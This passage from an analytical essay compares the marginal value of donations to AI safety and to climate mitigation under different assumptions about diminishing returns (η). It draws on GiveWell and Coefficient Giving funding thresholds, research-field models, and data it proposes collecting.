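The multipliers of 27 and 8 depend on premise 6, that returns are roughly logarithmic in both fields. If marginal value falls more slowly than that as funding grows, climate mitigation's larger funding has reduced its marginal value less, and AI safety's advantage shrinks. If it falls faster, the advantage grows. The curvature could also differ between the two fields, which can put climate mitigation ahead. Most of the available estimates of η come from other fields, and they range from about zero to about 3.

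### What η does to the multiplier

Suppose both fields have the same isoelastic curve, with the same k and the same η. Dividing one marginal value by the other gives

multiplier = (k / R_AI^η) ÷ (k / R_C^η) = (R_C / R_AI)^η

| Funding ratio | η = 0.375 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 (logarithmic) | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 20 | 89 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

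With a 20-fold gap in funding, the next dollar does 3 times as much good in AI safety as in climate at the lowest η in the table, and 89 times as much at the highest.

These figures assume an equal k, which means that a dollar would do the same good in both fields if they had the same funding. Few donors have a view about that. A donor who instead estimates what doubling each field's present funding would achieve can mostly ignore η, because with isoelastic returns

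marginal value = c × (value of a doubling ÷ R), where c = (1 − η) / (2^(1 − η) − 1)

The factor c is 1.21 when η is 0.5, approaches 1.44 as η approaches 1, and is 1.71 when η is 1.5. If η is the same in both fields, c cancels and the multiplier is the same as in the logarithmic formula. If η is 0.5 in climate and 1 in AI safety, the multiplier rises by a factor of 1.2, from 27 to about 33 on the 2025 figures, because with a higher η, more of the value of doubling a field's funding comes from the first dollars added.

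Curvature has a much larger effect on how long an advantage lasts. The next table assumes that a donor judged the multiplier to be 27 in 2025 and that climate giving stays at $15 billion. The η values are for AI safety.

| AI safety funding | η = 0.375 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.55 billion (2025) | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| $1.8 billion (2026) | 17 | 15 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| $6.84 billion (Chuzeville's base case for 2028) | 11 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

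### Two different curves

Suppose instead that the curves differ, with η at 0.5 for climate and 1 for AI safety, and that the next dollar would do equal good in the two fields if each received $100 million a year. Climate actually receives 150 times that amount, so its next dollar does 1/√150, or 8.2%, as much good as it would at $100 million. AI safety received $0.55 billion in 2025, or 5.5 times that amount, so its next dollar did 1/5.5, or 18%, as much good as it would at $100 million. The next dollar therefore does 2.2 times as much good in AI safety as in climate. If AI safety received $1.8 billion, its figure would fall to 5.6%, and the next dollar would do more good in climate.

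| AI safety funding | Multiplier if η is 1 in both | If η is 0.5 in climate and 1 in AI safety | If η is 1 in climate and 0.5 in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.55 billion | 27 | 2.2 | 64 |
| $1.22 billion | 12 | 1.0 | 43 |
| $1.8 billion | 8.3 | 0.68 | 35 |
| $4 billion | 3.8 | 0.31 | 24 |

The $100 million starting point is arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If the marginal values were equal at $1 billion a year, AI safety would still lead in the third column, by a factor of 7 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. If they were equal at $10 million, it would trail in both years. A donor whose argument relies on different curves therefore needs an estimate of η for each field and a funding level at which their marginal values are equal.

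### Where the figure of 0.375 comes from

The lowest η in the tables, which Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, also appears in a spreadsheet where Open Philanthropy divided $2.5 billion a year among four sets of health and income programmes. Staff entered η by hand, as 0.375 for three sets and 0.5 for the fourth. They also entered one point on each curve. For example, one point was $1 billion a year of health grants in low-income countries, all of which do at least 800 times as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000.

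The spreadsheet shows how strongly a low η affects the division of a budget. Under logarithmic returns, if a programme set's constant is half as large as another's, it should get half as much money. With isoelastic returns the best split is

R_1 / R_2 = (k_1 / k_2)^(1/η)

and at η = 0.375 the weaker set should get only 16% as much. A funder who faces flat curves can put most of the money in the better set before its next dollar loses its lead.

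In a comment on a forum post, an Open Philanthropy researcher said that an attempt to estimate the returns curve for GiveWell's top charities had produced a figure of about 0.38. This means that a 10% rise in annual spending would lower the value of the next dollar by about 3.8%. The comment doesn't include the data, and another reader asked to see them.

The researcher also gave a theoretical reason for low values of η, using the example of charities that hand out cash. Open Philanthropy values income on a logarithmic scale, so a dollar is worth 100 times more to someone with a hundredth of the income. That gives an η of 1 for each recipient, but a charity can add new recipients as it grows. Suppose it works across regions that start with $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and so on, and a dollar in each is worth 1 divided by the money already there. The charity always gives to the region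 with the least money. Raising every region below $10 million to that level costs $45 million, and raising every region below $20 million to that level costs $190 million. The budget grows by a factor of 4.2 while the value of the next dollar halves, so η for the whole charity is about 0.5.

Climate mitigation covers many countries and industries, so the same reasoning favours a flatter curve there than in AI safety. This holds only if donors move into new places as they give more. Some donors are doing so. Menon and Dooley report that foundation funding for food and farming in Africa rose from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024. But the United States and Europe still receive most of the money, and donors who keep adding to the same places will face the steeper curve that applies within each one.

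The original post had argued for steeper curves because other donors' money often rises and falls with one's own. Suppose a donor who supplies a tenth of a field's money doubles their giving. If nobody else changes theirs, the total rises by 10%, and under logarithmic returns the next dollar loses 9% of its value. But if the donor did so because a share price rose, and all the other donors hold the same shares, the total may double, in which case the next dollar loses half its value. The researcher replied that much of what poor people live on, such as government spending and subsistence farming, hardly follows the stock market from year to year. That reply is good for global health but weaker for AI safety, where many of the donors' fortunes depend on AI companies.

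### Inferring η from a funder's bar

A funder that sets a minimum standard and funds everything above it reveals the value of its next dollar. If its budget and bar both change while the available projects stay the same, then

η = ln(old bar ÷ new bar) ÷ ln(new budget ÷ old budget)

GiveWell comes close to meeting the first condition, because it sets its threshold where it expects to be able to fund every opportunity above it. It measures the threshold in multiples of a benchmark, and GiveWell had set it at 8 in November 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that it committed $418 million in grants in 2025, expects to commit about $1 billion in 2026, and lowered the threshold to 6 early in the year. The formula gives

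η = ln(8/6) ÷ ln(1,000/418) ≈ 0.33

This is close to Open Philanthropy's 0.375, but the available projects changed. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years and began looking for larger grants. Cuts to foreign aid also left urgent gaps, and around $50 million of the 2026 grants so far went to filling them. As a result, there was more to fund at any given threshold than in 2025.

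GiveWell estimates that the lower threshold itself may lead to about $90 million of extra grants in 2026. On that estimate it would have granted $910 million at a threshold of 8, and

η = ln(8/6) ÷ ln(1,000/910) ≈ 3.1

GiveWell's figures for the same year give an η of either 0.33 or 3.1, depending on how much of its growth came from the lower threshold. The second estimate holds the year's staff and opportunities fixed, as the definition of η requires. But it is probably too high for the long run, because GiveWell had only part of a year to find programmes between 6 and 8.

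GiveWell had already lowered its bar from 8 to 6 when its largest gift arrived. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion in July of that year (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The drop therefore can't measure the effect of the gift, though GiveWell may have expected more money from somewhere. A later cut could measure it. Coefficient lowered its own bar for global health in July and calculates that the new level is roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units. If GiveWell moved from 6 to 4.5 and nothing else changed, it could use about $2.2 billion a year with an η of 0.375, $1.3 billion with logarithmic returns, and $1.1 billion with an η of 3.

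Earlier changes allow the same calculation. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger 2021) announced that Open Philanthropy was raising its support for GiveWell from $100 million to $300 million and lowering its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced a cut in that support from $350 million to $100 million a year, under a higher bar. In the table, the bars in the first three rows are multiples of the value of a dollar given to someone earning $50,000, and those in the last two are GiveWell's.

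| Change | Bar | Money counted | η if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | 20% lower | $100 million to $300 million | 0.2 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | about 1,000 to 2,100 | $350 million to $100 million | 0.6 |
| Coefficient, 2026 | about 2,000 to 1,000 | $175 million to $1,000 million | 0.4 |
| GiveWell, 2026, all growth | 8 to 6 | $418 million to $1,000 million | 0.33 |
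| GiveWell, 2026, only grants due to the lower threshold | 8 to 6 | $910 million to $1,000 million | 3.1 |

The first three rows leave out other funders of the same programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that GiveWell raised $307 million from other donors in 2024. Adding $300 million to both sides raises η from 0.6 to 1.5 in the second row and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the third. Logarithmic returns are well within that range.

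The money also wasn't all spent when Open Philanthropy committed it. In 2021, GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million into the following year because it expected to find much better opportunities. It was already finding new ones quickly. Berger listed five grantees that were receiving some of the $300 million, none of which GiveWell had funded before. Ignoring these discoveries would make the returns curve for GiveWell's old list of projects look much flatter than it was.

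In late 2025, Coefficient Giving similarly lowered its global health bar only from about 2,100 to 2,000, even though Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% in about two years and Coefficient was increasing its spending. It attributes the small drop partly to a search for new opportunities that began in 2019. If spending had risen in line with assets, the formula would give an η of 0.12, which would reflect both how good the funder was at finding new opportunities and how fast the old ones ran out.

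Units are another source of error. When Coefficient and GiveWell staff assessed a sample of Coefficient's own grants in 2025, their two methods gave results that differed by a factor of about three. Coefficient then changed how it converts GiveWell's scores into its own, which raised its scores for GiveWell's grants by 44%. That revision is larger than the difference between a threshold of 8 and one of 6.

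The hardest problem is that funders can save money, so they set their bars with future years in mind. A funder that has long expected to grow will already have lowered its bar, so its budget can double without the bar moving. The formula would then give an η of zero, whatever the shape of the curve. Conversely, a funder that unexpectedly learns it will have more money in future can lower its bar before this year's budget rises. Coefficient describes its $1 billion as a one-off surge, so its 2026 budget has risen by more than its expected annual spending, which biases the estimate in the third row of the table downwards.

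Even a reliable estimate of η for GiveWell might be too low for either cause. Coefficient Giving thinks GiveWell's curve is flatter than that of its own global health work because GiveWell has more outside funders and mostly supports the direct delivery of health programmes, which is easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research. AI safety money goes mainly to research and policy. Climate philanthropists also pay for campaigns, lawsuits and diplomacy, but some of their work repeats a known task in new places, and GiveWell's η is a better guide to that work.

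### What research fields show

The study of computer chips is closer to AI safety because it deals with research. The η it implies depends on the unit of progress. While research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. The record fits an η of 1 if the benefit is the number of doublings. If the benefit is the number of transistors, it grew as the 4.8th power of research effort and η is about −3.8, which would mean that each extra researcher added far more than the one before.

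The choice of measure is easier for the causes themselves, because progress in both can be counted in absolute amounts. A donor to climate mitigation can count tonnes of emissions avoided, and a donor to AI safety can count percentage points of risk removed. But safety research might still progress proportionally, for instance if each new method catches a fixed share of the failures that the others miss.

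Suppose each doubling of AI safety funding removes a fraction f of whatever risk of catastrophe remains. If f is 10% and the risk starts at 10%, it falls to 9% after one doubling and 8.1% after two. The second doubling removes 0.9 percentage points where the first removed 1. In general

η = 1 − log₂(1 − f)

so η is 1.15 when f is 10%, and 2 when each doubling halves the risk. When f is 1%, returns are almost exactly logarithmic. People who are optimistic about what money can do in AI safety should therefore expect a steeper curve, at least on this model. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured f.

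Wagner-Döbler's square-root law for young fields suggests that returns diminish more slowly in AI safety than in climate. If AI safety follows that law and climate has the logarithmic returns of a mature field, the last column of the earlier table applies, and AI safety leads by 64 to 1 in 2025.

There are good reasons not to rely on that column. The study compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well that measures progress. It also counted people instead of money, and AI safety funding is growing faster than its staff, which for a few years makes returns to money steeper than returns to people. Much of climate philanthropy isn't research, so a field's scientific maturity may have little to do with its returns.

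Studies of how much a laboratory produces with a larger grant have a different limitation, because they measure returns within one team, while a field can also grow by adding teams. As in the cash charity example, returns within each team could be logarithmic while the field as a whole had an η of 0.5.

### Estimates for AI safety and other long-term causes

The bars in the table are all for global health. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the judgement by Coefficient's technical safety team that its impact per dollar held steady while its grants more than tripled. Taken literally, that implies an η of zero, and even if the team had overlooked a 30% fall in impact per dollar, η would be only about 0.3. But the team's staff also tripled, so this is another case in which the supply of fundable projects grew along with the budget.

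Michael Dickens's claim of no detectable diminishing returns, which Effective Altruism Concepts cites, supports the same conclusion, but a decline would have been very hard to detect. If a field's funding rises by 20%, the next dollar does 17% less good under logarithmic returns and 9% less with an η of 0.5. Nobody can estimate a grant's effect on existential risk that precisely, so we should expect to detect no decline at any plausible η. The claim also predates most of the growth in AI safety funding.

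Other people have guessed that returns in this area fall faster than logarithmically. In a forum discussion of long-term causes (those meant to protect future generations, including AI safety), one participant's reason was that funders had historically struggled to find good grants. Another cited an essay whose author thought the bar for such grants had fallen only slightly over several years of growth. Funders had started to pay for things like PhD programmes, which seemed somewhat less effective to the author than core organisations but still well worth funding.

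The essay's author nevertheless expected returns to fall faster in long-term causes than in global health. As a worst case, the author suggested projects that could absorb billions of dollars, such as vaccine development against new pandemics, and guessed that they were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best current opportunities. If AI safety had been in that position in 2025, and the next $1 billion on top of $0.55 billion could have bought only work a tenth as good as its marginal grants, its η over that range would have been 2.2. This overstates the decline the author had in mind, because the author was comparing with the best opportunities, which are better than the marginal ones.

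These views are compatible if the bar depends on expected funding over many years. The essay's author argued that donors to long-term causes care about the total ever spent on a problem, so new money lowers the value of the next dollar only when it exceeds what people already expected. On this view, a donor who knew in 2025 that AI safety giving would triple had already allowed for that growth, and should lower their estimate of the next dollar's value in 2026 only for unexpected growth. That may suit research, where results last, but it fits less well with work that has to happen every year, such as testing each new AI model.

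### What is known about climate

Foundation giving to climate mitigation more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, which would be a useful test of the returns curve if anyone had measured results the same way throughout. The value of the next dollar should have fallen to about half its earlier level if returns are logarithmic, and to roughly three-quarters if η is 0.375. Menon and Dooley break down the giving by region, industry and strategy, with clean electricity receiving the most of any sector, at $840 million in 2024. Their data don't include tonnes avoided or any other measure of results, so they can't be used to distinguish a steep curve from a flat one.

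The returns curve also shifted during those years. Clean energy became cheaper, so a campaign that persuaded a government to build more of it could avoid more emissions for the same budget. Comparing tonnes per dollar in 2020 and 2024 would mix that improvement with any decline caused by extra philanthropy. A better test would compare grants of the same kind in countries where philanthropy grew at different rates.

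Money from governments and companies gives another reason to expect a flat curve in climate. In the earlier formula a/(P + sG), where s is the share of other money that does the same work as philanthropy, a change in philanthropy alone has an apparent curvature of

η = P / (P + sG)

With $15 billion of climate philanthropy, $2,200 billion of other investment and an s of 1%, the apparent η is 0.4, even though returns to all the money together are logarithmic. A given percentage increase in philanthropy raises the total by a smaller percentage, so the next philanthropic dollar loses less of its value. Coefficient Giving has this mechanism in mind when it connects GiveWell's flat curve to GiveWell's other funders.

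The formula can also flatten AI safety's curve. Suppose AI companies and governments spend $5 billion a year on safety, the illustrative value of G used earlier. If 1% of that spending does the same work as philanthropy, the apparent η for AI safety in 2026 is 0.97. If half does, η is 0.42, about the same as for climate. A donor should therefore expect a steeper curve in AI safety if they think independent groups do work that companies won't, such as criticising the companies. If they think company safety teams mostly do what independent researchers would have done, the formula gives them no reason to treat the two curves differently.

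The arguments for a flatter curve in climate seem slightly stronger than those for a flatter curve in AI safety. The climate arguments rest on the number of places donors can expand into and the amount of other money in the field, both of which are easy to observe. The AI safety arguments rest on a disputed measure of scientific progress and on grantmakers' judgements of their own work. Neither set gives a reliable value of η.

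### Data that would settle the question

The most useful number would be grantmakers' estimates of how much more they could spend this year if they accepted grants half as good as their current worst one. If AI safety funders could increase spending from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, η would be 1. If they could reach $7.2 billion, it would be 0.5, and if only $2.9 billion, it would be 1.5. The equivalent totals for climate, starting from $15 billion, are $30 billion, $60 billion and $24 billion. Asking about a single year avoids the problem of projects that funders discover later, but the answers would describe only the short-run curve.

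Funding records would be more convincing evidence than answers to questions. A funder could publish every proposal it scored in a year, including those it rejected, with the amount requested and the estimated good per dollar. Anyone could then rank the proposals and see how fast the total amount requested grows as the minimum good per dollar falls. The scores would need to use the same units every year, and reviewers should set them before they know the budget.

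A sudden change in a funder's wealth can also reveal the returns curve, if the change is unrelated to the quality of the projects. Coefficient gives declining assets as one reason for the higher funding bar in 2023. The grants that GiveWell dropped or delayed because of that cut would show what the lost money would have achieved. Climate funders whose wealth comes from technology shares could make the same comparison.

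That method is much less useful in AI safety. When the shares of AI companies rise, donors have more to give, but the rise often comes with faster progress in AI, which can make safety work more urgent and leave less time for it. That changes the value of a grant at any level of funding. The best test in AI safety might be a funder entering or leaving the field for personal reasons, such as a death or a divorce, while the technology stays the same.
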